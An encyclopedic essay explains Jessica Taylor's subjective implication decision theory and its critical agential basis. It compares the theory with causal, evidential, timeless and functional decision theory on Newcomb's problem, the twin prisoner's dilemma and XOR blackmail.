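# Jessica Taylor's Subjective Implication Decision Theory

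## Critical agentialism: starting from the agent's point of view

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose among actions. In 2020, Jessica Taylor proposed subjective implication decision theory (SIDT) for an agent that believes it runs on a computer. Under SIDT, the agent should take whichever action implies the most reward according to its own beliefs. The rule is based on critical agentialism, a philosophical view that treats an agent's observations and actions as basic and explains causes, physical laws and computers in terms of them.

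The view responds to a puzzle about programs that make choices. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, so an agent that believes it is such a program seems to have only one possible action in any situation, but it must compare several to make a decision. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, asked what such a program "could have" done, and how to picture a world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it does not actually do. They concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of such suppositions.

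Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Soares and Fallenstein also belonged to. She presented the decision theory as the sequel to an essay on metaphysics, "A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics".

### What the rival theories suppose

Four other theories give their own accounts of what an agent should consider when it weighs an action:

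- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it.
- Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2010: choose as if setting the output of the computation one carries out, after updating on what one has seen.
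- Functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017): choose as if setting the output of one's decision function wherever it is computed.

CDT and EDT are the two traditional decision theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes them by how outcomes depend on acts, which CDT takes to be causal and not merely evidential. Both run into the puzzle about deterministic programs. EDT needs the probability of an outcome given that the agent takes some action, but if the agent is certain that it will not take that action, the condition has probability zero and the conditional probability is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty does not fix this. Soares and Fallenstein showed this with an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of its options and would take the better one only if cosmic rays struck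 its circuits. Given that it takes the better action, the agent has been damaged and should pay to have itself reset, so the better action looks worse.

CDT has a different problem. In its usual formal version, the agent draws a causal diagram, finds the node that represents its own action, cuts that node off from its causes, and sets its value directly. But an accurate description of a computer contains transistors and no single item labelled "the action", so someone has to decide where to cut.

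TDT and FDT avoid that cut by placing the choice in the computation instead of the hardware. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger published, the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant described the underlying contrast as thinking "I am an algorithm" versus thinking "I am a physical object". Taylor accepts neither description. Her agent runs on a computer, which carries out a computation, but the agent is neither the computer nor the computation. She argued for this metaphysical claim before she offered any rule of choice, an unusual order in this literature. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, an essay of July 2026, objects that defenders of FDT rely on contestable claims about reality (such as that other branches of it exist, or that a choice can alter the past) while arguing as if the dispute were only about the meaning of "rational".

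### From actions to consequences

Taylor describes her approach as reversing the usual order of explanation. On her reading, the rival theories begin with physics, derive consequences from it, and then define an agent as something that picks actions for their consequences. She begins with the agent, defines consequences in terms of what the agent can do and then see, and defines physics in terms of consequences.

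"Agential" means that the account is written from the standpoint of something that receives observations, thinks and takes actions. Taylor considered the word "subjective" but rejected it because a subject might observe without being able to act. "Critical" means that everything the agent believes about the world is a conjecture that can be criticized for contradicting itself or conflicting with observation. This draws on Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation.

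Taylor uses refutability to say what claims mean, whereas Popper used it mainly to separate science from other things. In her sense, a claim is falsifiable if, supposing it is false, some policy open to the agent would show that it is false. A policy is a function from the history of observations to an action, in effect a complete plan for responding to whatever the agent sees. The agent may still believe things it could never test, but only the conditions of refutation precisely define what a law or an object is from the agent's point of view. The word "open" assumes that the agent can choose. Taylor explicitly takes a kind of free will as one of her starting points, and she uses the essay to find out whether it leads to contradictions.

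The simplest candidate for a law about the agent is "I will take action A". An agent that believes this can refute it by taking any other action. The prediction comes true if the agent takes A, but a law would have to hold whatever policy the agent adopted. The same problem applies to "I will take action f()", where f is a function that the agent can compute and that returns an action. The agent can compute f, see that it returns "left", and go right.

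Taylor's argument excludes only a rule that fixes the agent's action and that the agent can consult before acting. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ordinary determinists never supposed the function to be known. The universe itself might be the only machine able to compute it, and might finish only when the agent acts. The argument doesn't rule out that kind of determinism, and it needs to allow it, because Taylor later lets the agent believe that it runs on a deterministic machine.

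Claims about consequences, by contrast, can be falsifiable. For example, if the claim "If I take action A, I will immediately afterwards observe O" is false, the agent can find out by taking A and looking. A conjunction of finitely many falsifiable claims is also falsifiable, because if it is false, at least one of the claims is false, and the policy that refutes that claim also refutes the conjunction. The agent can therefore believe "If I take A, I will observe O; if I take B, I will observe P", and both halves have a definite meaning even though it will take only one of the two actions and test only one half on this occasion.

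Taylor answers the puzzle about deterministic programs by starting with the agent's beliefs about what it would see after each action. These beliefs have content because the agent could test any one of them, and it can hold them without imagining a world in which a fixed program departs from its code. Standard utility theory already assumes that actions have consequences, so a decision theory can start from these beliefs.

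### From consequences to causes and physics

The same test extends to causes in the outside world. One example is the hypothesis that if someone strikes a certain match, it will light immediately. If this is false, an agent that can strike the match and see whether it is alight can refute it, but an agent that has no way to strike the match cannot. Taylor uses this difference to define causation, so a causal claim is a claim about what an agent with certain abilities would find if it intervened. She compares the idea to the work of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose mathematics of causation also rests on interventions from outside the system. She has also likened it to constructor theory, the physicist David Deutsch's programme for stating the laws of nature as claims about which transformations are possible and which are impossible.

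Because agents' abilities differ, what a physical law means to an agent depends on its apparatus. Taylor's example is gravity. An agent drops an object from a height it chooses, in whole millimetres, while a camera records the object's height every millisecond and prints the results. If gravity is constant, the height follows the quadratic formula h(t) = h₀ − ½gt² until the object reaches the ground. An object released at 1,000 millimetres should be at about 951 millimetres after a tenth of a second. If the formula fails at any height the agent can choose, by an amount the camera can register, the agent could run an experiment that reveals the failure.

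So the agent can falsify the law for this apparatus and to this precision, but not the law that gravity is constant everywhere. The printout must also really come from a camera pointed at the object, which Taylor calls a bridge condition. Otherwise the agent would be testing some other law, or none.

On Taylor's account, the local law has a precise meaning, while the agent may believe the universal law without being able to specify its meaning as precisely. This is a drawback of the view as well as a clarification, since most people take the universal law to be the real content of physics and the experiment to be limited evidence about it.

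### Running on a computer

The agent can now apply the same method to itself. Let C be a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. C's input, called its observation, comes from a sensor such as a camera, and its output, called its action, drives a motor. C also keeps a record of its whole history, which the agent can later use to check whether C has followed a given set of rules, at least in the states C can reach.

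What would it mean for the agent to run on C? Taylor gives two ways in which the claim could turn out to be false:

- There is a policy that the agent could adopt, and a time t, such that at t the agent would observe one thing and C another.
- There is a policy that the agent could adopt, and a time t, such that at t the agent would take one action and C another.

To carry out such a test, the agent follows the policy up to time t and then compares C's record with what it saw and did. If no policy would produce a mismatch, the agent "effectively runs on" C. Taylor adds "effectively" because she does not insist that the two conditions are all there is to running on a computer. The conditions are still demanding, since a machine that matched the agent's actual behaviour for a lifetime would fail them if its record would have differed from what the agent saw and did under some other policy.

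The two conditions allow the agent to run on more than one computer, so copies of an agent need no special treatment. If C and a duplicate C′ receive the same inputs, both can match the agent under every policy, and the agent then effectively runs on both.

This definition contains a tension that must be harmless for the whole account to work. The rules of C are fixed, so anyone who knew them and all the inputs could work out C's action at time t, and only policies that lead to that action would fit. Yet the hypothesis "I effectively run on C" covers every policy the agent could adopt, as though all of them were still available. Taylor looked for a contradiction between these two ideas and explained why the obvious attempts to find one fail. She did not claim to have proved the ideas consistent, and she later called the account underspecified and in places problematic.

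### Can the agent find out what it will do?

The obvious attempt uses the method that refuted "I will take action f()". The agent simulates C, sees what C does at time t, and does something else. Since the agent runs on C, this would show that C both does and does not take a certain action.

C may run forever, so the agent cannot simulate it to the end and has to pick some time t. Suppose C performs one step per clock tick. An agent running on C then needs at least t ticks, and in practice many more, to simulate t steps of C. By the time it knows what C does at t, it has already acted, so it cannot use that knowledge to contradict its action.

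This reasoning covers step-by-step simulation. An agent might also prove something about its own action without simulating the machine, and a limit on simulation speed doesn't prevent that.

In a second attempt, a much faster outside computer would run a copy of C ahead of time, find the action that C will take at t, and display it to the agent before t. The agent would then seem to have the knowledge that it could not get for itself.

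But the display is one of C's inputs, and C's action may depend on it. To run the copy accurately, the fast computer must give it the same display that the agent will see, which is what the computer has to calculate. If the only actions are left and right, there are four policies to check, since a policy specifies one action after seeing "left" and one after seeing "right". A display is correct if the agent then takes the action shown.

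| Policy | Action after "left" | Action after "right" | Correct displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the display | left | right | either |
| Do the opposite | right | left | none |
| Always go left | left | left | "left" |
| Always go right | right | right | "right" |

If the agent does the opposite of what is displayed, the fast computer cannot display a correct prediction. C still behaves lawfully whichever word appears, so this shows only that the display cannot work as advertised, not that C is contradictory. If the agent obeys the display, either word would be correct. The rules of C then do not settle which word appears, and the fast computer ends up determining the action it was supposed to predict. There is a single correct word only if the agent ignores the display.

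Taylor concluded that this attempt at a paradox does not succeed as it stands. The table shows more precisely that an agent that regards all four policies as open to it cannot also believe that the display will be correct whatever policy it adopts, because the policy of doing the opposite of what is displayed would make the display wrong. In discussion with commenters, Taylor said that, in general, free choice and perfect predictors are compatible as long as the agent cannot observe predictions of its own future actions. This condition allows Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about prediction and choice, because the agent in that problem does not need to see the prediction.

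Taylor also considered whether the agent and the computer might compete as causes. If the agent's action at t and C's action at t both move the motor, one of them seems superfluous. Her definition of causation suggests that, to test C's action as a separate cause, the agent has to intervene on it, for example by building a circuit beforehand that overwrites C's output at t. Then the earlier decision fixes C's output, and the agent's choice at t no longer influences it. If the agent leaves C alone, its choice at t determines the output. These cases are mutually exclusive, so the agent never finds the two causes competing. If it builds the circuit, it also effectively stops running on C, at least for that step.

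### Drescher's choice machine

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* offers the alternative that Taylor takes most seriously. Drescher asks what choice could amount to in a universe where everything that will happen is already fixed. His answer is the "choice machine", which holds assertions of the form "if I do X, Y will probably occur" and uses them to select actions in pursuit of a goal. An observer can ask whether the assertions are true, whether the action served the goal, and whether the machine would have acted differently, and done better, with a different assertion. If those questions have answers, the machine makes choices, even though its actions were settled from the moment it started.

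Drescher thus identifies agents from outside, by how their workings connect with their goals, while Taylor starts from the point of view of an agent that already takes itself to be choosing. She does not expect to disagree with him about the result of any experiment, but they disagree about whether the future is fixed independently of any point of view. Drescher describes the universe as a completed block, seen from no point within it. Taylor denies that there is any such view. She holds that every description belongs to some agent at some place and time, and that for an agent about to act, its own next action is not yet determined.

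A clear advantage of Drescher's approach is that it applies to other people and machines as readily as to oneself. Taylor conceded that her account was close to solipsism as it stood, because it had a single agent conceiving of the world, and that she had yet to explain what it would mean for other agents to exist.

### Does the outside view override the inside one?

Several readers thought Taylor had explained why an agent whose actions are determined feels free, but had mistaken that feeling for freedom. One argued that if a predictor can work out someone's action from the outside, that person has no free will in any strong sense, only an illusion of it that arises because people cannot predict their own decisions. On this view, the third-person facts take precedence over the feeling, just as someone who feels like a million dollars is not a millionaire without a million in the bank.

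Taylor replied that the agent never tries to take an action and finds that the computer, C, prevents it. As for precedence, she held that whether something is settled depends on the standpoint, much as speed depends on the observer in the theory of relativity. Before she wrote her essay, it was not yet determined whether she would write it, and afterwards it was. Each statement is true from its own time. She also held that a so-called third-person view is only somebody's first-person view from elsewhere.

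Her critic objected that relativity does not make everything relative, since the speed of light is the same for all observers. Determinism, the critic said, is a claim about the universe as a whole. If it is true, the future is fixed at every moment, and anyone who believes on Monday that Tuesday's decision is undetermined is wrong. Taylor agreed that "determined" was confusing in her example and replaced it with "already happened". That is a large concession, because every determinist accepts that an event can lie in the future on Monday and in the past on Wednesday. The example no longer bears on whether the laws and the present state of the world fix what will happen.

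The critic assumed that some facts about the whole universe belong to no standpoint, which Taylor denies. She pointed out that nobody had found a contradiction in her account. The critic answered that being consistent does not make a theory true, but she had never claimed that it did.

Taylor also argued from the practice of science. People have reason to believe physics because it explains observations, including the results of experiments, and experimenters have to act. An account of the world that leaves out observers and their actions therefore removes the grounds for accepting physics. This is persuasive as a point about evidence, but it does not show that physical things depend on agents for what they are, since acting may be basic to how people learn about the world without being basic to the world itself. A commenter made the relevant complaint that "basic" has more than one meaning.

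The decision theory depends on whether an agent could have acted differently. A determinist can accept that no agent learns its action before taking it, but Taylor's account of consequences needs more than this ignorance. It gives meaning to "If I take B, I will observe P" through a test that the agent could perform, and an agent that was always going to take A could not have performed that test. One commenter noted that agents in a deterministic universe do test theories, for example by dropping two different weights and seeing them land together. Taylor replied that they can compare several occasions by assuming the occasions are alike, but cannot make a meaningful claim about what another action would have led to on a particular occasion.

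Taylor also held that without real choices one could still score every action, but there would be no sense in which the agent "can" pick the highest. A commenter who had noticed the same difficulty suggested treating unrealised possibilities as useful stories, which people tell because evolution has equipped them to learn that way, and asked why choices still had to be real. Taylor asked in return whether such stories were a way of speeding up evolution, which left the commenter's question open. A determinist such as Drescher does have a sense of "can", based on how the machine would have behaved with different assertions in its store. Taylor gives reasons in her essay for preferring her starting point to his, but she does not argue that his is incoherent.

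## The decision rule and its dispute with causal decision theory

An agent using SIDT works out what its beliefs imply about each available action. Suppose they imply, for every such action a, "If I take a, I will get reward r(a)". The agent then takes the action with the largest r(a). Taylor states the rule for policies, but when only one decision remains, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

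Taylor assumes the agent can observe its rewards, as in reinforcement learning, where a program receives a numerical signal after it acts. This makes claims about reward falsifiable in her sense. She leaves goals the agent cannot observe for later work. She admits the rule is ambiguous when the agent has only partial knowledge. In places she calls the rule "subjective causal decision theory" or "subjective CDT", which is confusing because she contrasts it with CDT.

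### Five dollars or ten

An agent will take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table and then receive a matching reward of 5 or 10. The problem description gives it the beliefs "If I take the $5 bill, I will get 5" and "If I take the $10 bill, I will get 10", so it takes the $10 bill.

The choice takes more work to describe once the agent believes that it runs on a computer, C, whose motor does the lifting. Taylor connects the agent to the bill through a chain of beliefs:

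1. If I select "pick up the $5 bill" at time t, then C selects it at t.
2. If C selects it at t, then C will hold the $5 bill at some time between t and t + k, where k is the longest that picking up a bill can take.
3. If C holds the $5 bill, I will get a reward of 5.
4. Therefore, if I select "pick up the $5 bill" at t, I will get a reward of 5.

The first belief comes from the hypothesis that the agent effectively runs on C, and the second from the physics of C and the bill. A matching chain leads from the $10 bill to a reward of 10. CDT gives the same verdict, because holding a bill is an ordinary effect of reaching for it. (An agent that reasons by proof can still go wrong here, by proving something misleading about the bill it will not take.)

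### The twin and the predictor

SIDT and CDT disagree when something the agent does not cause still matches its action. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a second computer, C′, starts in the same state as C and follows the same rules. Each computer either cooperates or defects. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects.

| | C′ cooperates | C′ defects |
|---|---|---|
| C cooperates | 10 | 0 |
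| C defects | 11 | 1 |

The agent's belief that it runs on C implies "If I cooperate, C cooperates" and "If I defect, C defects", but nothing about C′. Since C and C′ have the same starting state and the same rules, they act alike as long as they receive the same observations. In Taylor's version, their observations can first differ when the rewards arrive, after both have acted. So the agent believes "If I cooperate, C and C′ both cooperate" and "If I defect, C and C′ both defect". This rules out the outcomes worth 0 and 11. The agent cooperates because cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields 1.

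This requires equal observations. If C′ saw a different number on the wall before acting, the shared rules would no longer guarantee a match, and the agent's beliefs would imply nothing definite about its reward.

Newcomb's problem replaces the twin with a predictor. The agent may take only box A, which is closed, or both A and a second box that holds $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in A if it predicted that the agent would take only A, and otherwise left A empty.

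| | Box A is full | Box A is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box A | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taylor's agent believes that the predictor filled box A if and only if the agent will take only box A. This belief implies "If I take only box A, I will have $1,000,000" and "If I take both boxes, I will have $1,000", so the agent takes only box A.

### The case for defecting and taking both boxes

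Causalists, the defenders of CDT, reply that the agent has mistaken a sign of good fortune for a means of getting it. The money is already in box A or it isn't, and nothing the agent does can change that. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more whether box A is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing). The agent's choice likewise doesn't cause the twin's act, and defecting adds 1 to the agent's payoff whatever the twin does.

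This is the dominance argument, and it does not depend on how likely box A is to be full. If p is the agent's probability that it is full, CDT assigns a value of p × $1,000,000 to taking only box A and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 to taking both boxes. The agent may lower p as it becomes more inclined to take both, but the difference is $1,000 whatever p is.

A case in Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* isolates the disagreement by removing the extra $1,000. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, have identical contents. A predictor put $100 in each if it foresaw that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 in each if it foresaw Righty. An agent certain that the prediction is correct believes "If I take Lefty, I will get $100" and "If I take Righty, I will get $10", so under SIDT it takes Lefty. Gallow argues that the agent has no reason to prefer either box, and that it confuses control over what it can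 reasonably believe about the money with control over the money itself.

To clear up the confusion, Gallow imagines a friend who can see inside the boxes. If both boxes hold $100 and the agent pays a large fee to take Lefty, the friend sees that the fee is wasted, because the agent could have taken the same $100 from Righty for free. In Newcomb's problem, such a friend would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever box A held.

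Taylor could reply that the friend's knowledge belongs to a different standpoint from the agent's. If the friend described the contents, the agent would be learning a prediction of its own action, which her account excludes. But even if the friend says nothing, the agent already knows that any well-informed friend would hope for the same choice, and it is hard to see why the agent should ignore this.

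### "My action" and C's action

Taylor holds that the dominance argument does not apply to her agent, because CDT and SIDT vary different things. As she reads CDT, the agent considers an intervention on C's physical action. In the twin problem, this changes C but not C′, which is a separate machine. Under SIDT, the agent considers "my action", which it believes will equal C's action, and works out what this implies about C′ or the predictor.

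A commenter on Taylor's post objected that an agent that regards its action as undetermined should take both boxes. Taylor answered that her agent believes the contents of the box follow logically from its action. The agent can therefore believe its choice is free without treating the contents as independent of that choice.

That explains how her agent reasons, but it doesn't refute the dominance argument. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, states the argument's conditions. The agent must be certain that it has no present influence over some fact, and must prefer the outcome of one option whether or not the fact holds. Taylor's agent has the required preferences. It also has no influence, in the ordinary sense, over whether the box is full, because the predictor settled that earlier. It escapes the argument only because Taylor defines an action's consequences as what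 the agent would observe after taking it, which makes a full box a consequence of taking only box A. This definition replaces the causalist's notion of causation, and someone who keeps the ordinary notion can keep the argument.

Ordinary language gives some support to each side. Suppose box A is empty. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, observes that the natural answer to "What would happen if you took only that box?" is that you would get an empty box. He allows that a very reliable predictor can make another reading available, on which the past would have been different too. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, illustrates the two readings with a man at the edge of a roof. We hold the scene below him fixed when we say "If he had jumped, he would have died", but we reason back from the jump to what must have led to it when we say "If he had jumped, there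 would have been a net". Causalists hold that only the first kind of conditional tracks an act's effects.

The same dispute affects Taylor's claim that her agent's belief about the predictor is falsifiable. The agent can test the belief by choosing and then opening box A. But the belief supports both halves of the comparison only if it holds whichever option the agent takes. A causalist will say that the agent could refute it by taking both boxes if box A is full, or by taking only box A if it is empty. Taylor has to answer that the contents would have been different if the agent had made that choice, which the causalist denies.

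McNamara, following the philosopher James Joyce, makes the causalist's assumption explicit. In a genuine Newcomb problem, the agent must believe that it can make the prediction wrong, even if it is certain that it won't. Taylor's agent believes that none of its available policies would make the prediction wrong, so by Joyce's standard it does not face Newcomb's problem.

### What happens if the laws are deterministic

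C and C′ share a starting state, a set of rules and a history of observations, so if an intervention on C alone makes it defect while C′ cooperates, at least one machine has broken its rules. Philosophers have recently raised a general version of this problem against CDT. If the laws of nature are deterministic, an agent could have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different. Most causalists reply, following David Lewis, by holding the past fixed and supposing a small violation of the laws just before the act.

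Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, devised bets that exploit this reply. In one of them, H is a statement about the distant past, and the agent is almost certain of a set of deterministic laws. Given those laws, H determines that the agent will take the first bet, and the falsity of H determines that it will take the second. McNamara gives these payoffs:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $1 | −$10 |
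| Second bet | $10 | −$1 |

The second bet does better in both columns, so the dominance argument supports it. But an agent that takes the second bet can be almost certain that H is false and that it will lose $1, while one that takes the first can be almost certain of winning $1. McNamara, a causalist, finds the second bet absurd. An agent that was fully certain of the laws would take the first bet under SIDT, because its beliefs would imply a gain of $1 from the first and a loss of $1 from the second.

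Elga proved that the trouble extends to every theory that values an option by its expected value supposing the agent takes it, including EDT and the standard versions of CDT. He uses two cases in which the same agent can raise its hand or not. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold. The agent thinks D is more likely than not. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises its hand now.

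In the first case, raising the hand is a bet on D and not raising it is a bet against D. It seems obvious that the agent should raise its hand. In the second case, the agent cares greatly that H be true and has a slight preference for not raising its hand. The payoffs have the form of Newcomb's problem, so a causalist should favour not raising it. Elga writes the probabilities on each supposition as follows:

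| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose the hand goes up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose it stays down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark combinations that the definitions rule out. The first verdict requires the probability of D, supposing the hand is raised, to exceed the probability of not-D, supposing the hand stays down, so a > d + f. The second verdict has to hold however much the agent cares about H, so raising the hand must not make H more probable, which means a + b ≤ d. Together these give a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a, which is a contradiction. We therefore have to reject at least one of the two verdicts or the method of valuing options by supposition.

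Elga's proof helps Taylor because it shows that, in such cases, nobody can always follow the causalist's advice to hold fixed what the agent cannot influence. The past and the laws are both beyond the agent's influence, and no way of supposing an act can leave the probabilities of both unchanged in every case. But the proof does not settle which verdict to abandon, though an agent under SIDT abandons the second. Elga, a causalist, found ways to reject each assumption but endorsed none of them.

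Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024) defends both verdicts by arguing that the agent's probabilities start the same in both cases but need not stay the same. As the agent deliberates, the prizes on offer can make it more confident of one act, and so more confident that the laws predicted that act. Its probabilities in the two cases can therefore differ by the time it acts, and Elga's inequalities then no longer apply to a single set of probabilities. An agent that faces both bets at once has a different problem, because the payoffs are added together. Fusco points out that not raising the hand then dominates only if the small prize for it exceeds the stake on D. On this defence, the dominance argument still holds in Newcomb's problem itself.

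Other causalists reject the dominance argument in Ahmed's case but accept it in Newcomb's problem. McNamara's version of CDT recommends the first of Ahmed's bets but also recommends taking both boxes. Kment (2023), in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, proposes that an agent evaluate each option assuming that it is compatible with all the facts that the agent's decision does not affect.

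Kment's proposal seems to support Taylor about the twin. The unaffected facts include the twin's act, the shared starting state and the shared rules. Cooperating is compatible with all of these only if the twin cooperates, and defecting only if the twin defects, so the comparison is again 10 against 1. Newcomb's problem is different if the predictor is merely good at judging character, since either choice is then compatible with either content of the box. Taylor treats the two problems as nearly the same, but her case is stronger for the twin, where shared rules explain the match, than for Newcomb's problem, where she just assumes the agent believes the predictor is right. If the predictor worked by running an exact copy of C, her case would be equally strong in both.

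### A predictor that is right 99% of the time

All of Taylor's derivations rely on certainty. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent's beliefs now imply only that taking box A alone will bring $1,000,000 or nothing, and that taking both will bring $1,001,000 or $1,000. No single reward r(a) follows from either action, so the rule as stated gives no answer. There are several ways to extend it:

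| What the agent compares | Only box A | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least it is sure to get | $0 | $1,000 | Both boxes |
| The average reward, given each choice | $990,000 | $11,000 | Only box A |
| The average reward, with a fixed probability p that A is full | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |

The $11,000 is the expected value of a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. A small chance that one of the machines malfunctions creates the same gap in the twin problem.

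Taylor's post does not give the probabilities or explain how the agent should use them. Her verdict on the perfect predictor rules out the fixed probability p, which always favours taking both boxes. It does not decide between the other two extensions, because both favour taking only box A when the predictor is certain to be right. They differ once the predictor can make a mistake.

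## Comparison with evidential, timeless and functional decision theory

One way to extend SIDT to an unreliable predictor is to compare the average reward given each choice, which is what EDT does. Taylor originally wrote in her post that SIDT diverged from EDT, as well as from CDT and FDT. A commenter asked where it diverged from EDT, which seemed to give the same answer on every problem she had discussed. Taylor agreed that the theories looked quite similar and changed the text to say that SIDT agrees with both TDT and EDT on those problems. She added that she no longer saw how EDT and TDT differed, except that EDT can go wrong when an agent is sure of its own action.

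### Implication and conditional probability

EDT scores an action a by taking the value u(o) of each possible outcome o, weighting it by the probability of o given a, and adding up the results:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

An SIDT agent instead looks for a reward that its beliefs imply for each action. If the agent is certain that it will get r(a) if it takes a, then it gives zero probability to taking a and getting anything else. If it also gives positive probability to taking a, the probability of r(a) given a is 1, so V(a) is r(a). EDT therefore makes the same choice as SIDT whenever the agent's beliefs imply a definite reward for each action and the agent gives every action positive probability.

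EDT and SIDT can differ when the agent rules an action out, because the action's value is then undefined under EDT. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that could take $100 is certain that it will take $1 instead, so under EDT it takes the $1. Under SIDT, the agent can still believe that taking the $100 would bring it $100, because this belief comes from the physics of hands and banknotes.

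A defender of EDT can reply that an agent should not have to evaluate actions it considers impossible. The framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s does not require such evaluations, and it is one way to model an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The older framework of the statistician Leonard Savage separates states of the world from acts, which it treats as functions from states to consequences. The agent assigns no probabilities to its own acts, and it has to rank every such function, even one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

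Jeffrey and Bolker use a single collection of propositions, in which "I take the $10 bill" has a probability just as "It is raining" does. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it will take a $5 bill and a 70% chance that it will take a $10 bill. The two acts are worth 5 and 10, and "I take one of the bills" is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5. Under EDT, the agent takes the $10 bill because that act has the highest value. The agent leaves out anything it considers impossible, so if it became certain that it would not take the $10 bill, that act would drop out of the comparison.

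The Jeffrey-Bolker framework doesn't determine which propositions the agent can make true, and a causalist can use it with a different decision rule. Taylor assumes the agent's ability to act, which the framework's probabilities and values don't provide.

### XOR blackmail

The best-known objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, but it is evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to advise against it. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer a different case because this one requires an agent that is unsure of its own desires. An agent that noticed its craving for cigarettes would already have evidence of the lesion, and smoking would add no more.

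Their preferred case is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A truthful predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. The letter explains this arrangement.

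Once the letter arrives, paying implies that the house has no termites and the agent loses $1,000, while refusing implies that the house has termites and the agent loses $1,000,000. Paying looks far better, and Taylor confirmed that an SIDT agent pays. An EDT agent also pays, because the probability of termites is 0 given that it pays and 1 given that it refuses. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites and costs $1,000 whether or not they are there.

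FDT also advises refusing, but for a different reason: the agent's way of responding to letters affects when it receives one. The possible losses, if the predictor makes no mistakes, are as follows:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that pays when it gets the letter | $1,000,000, no letter | $1,000, letter |
| An agent that refuses when it gets the letter | $1,000,000, letter | $0, no letter |

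Suppose that the chance of termites is 1%. The expected losses are then:

- **Paying:** 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- **Refusing:** 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Being disposed to pay costs an extra $990 on average and doesn't make termites less likely. It only means that the letter arrives when the house is sound. Soares and Levinstein argue that refusing is better with or without termites. They give the loss for a payer whose house has termites as $1,001,000, but a perfect predictor would not have sent that payer a letter, so the loss is $1,000,000. With this correction, refusing is as good as paying if there are termites and $1,000 better if there are none, which still supports their conclusion.

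Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone who can predict an EDT agent can extract money from it by sending it carefully chosen good news. Knowing itself better would not protect the agent, because it pays even if it knows in advance that it will. The same is true under SIDT.

XOR blackmail is a more serious problem for Taylor than the causalist's complaint about Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, hold that EDT is flawed but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, since theories such as FDT give the same verdict as EDT there. In XOR blackmail, FDT and CDT both give a different verdict from EDT, while SIDT gives the same one.

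Taylor could defend paying by comparing only agents that have received the letter. Among them, those that pay lose $1,000 and those that refuse lose $1,000,000. A defender of FDT also counts the agents that received no letter, which include most refusers. But an SIDT agent would count them too if it chose its response before any letter came and averaged over the chance of termites. It would then plan to refuse, but would pay if the letter arrived.

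### Is the agent a computation?

The theories disagree about termites because they connect an action to the rest of the world differently. Soares and Levinstein treat an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm, which may have other instances elsewhere. Under FDT, the agent supposes that the algorithm returns a different output and that everything depending on that output changes accordingly. A predictor that models the agent depends on the output, but termites don't, so the agent holds the probability of termites fixed.

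Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. That the answer is 7336 is a mathematical fact, and so is an algorithm's output for a given input, so the agent has to suppose that a mathematical fact is different in order to compare its options.

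Taylor objects that it is unclear what intervening on a logical fact would mean, since logic has no place for interventions. She thinks people arrived at the idea because they identified the agent with a computation, which makes the agent's actions logical facts. Her agent, which merely runs on a computer, works out what follows from "I take action a" and checks whether that is consistent with running on the computer. She considered this a major advance over TDT. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she argued more generally that there is no good account of logical counterfactuals.

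Yudkowsky and Soares might not accept her diagnosis. They say they take no position on what computations are and speak of a logical object only to simplify the explanation. They also regard the lack of a theory of impossible suppositions as a technical gap, because mathematicians already reason about conjectures that may turn out to be false. But their method needs such a theory whatever the agent is. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that the method also needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

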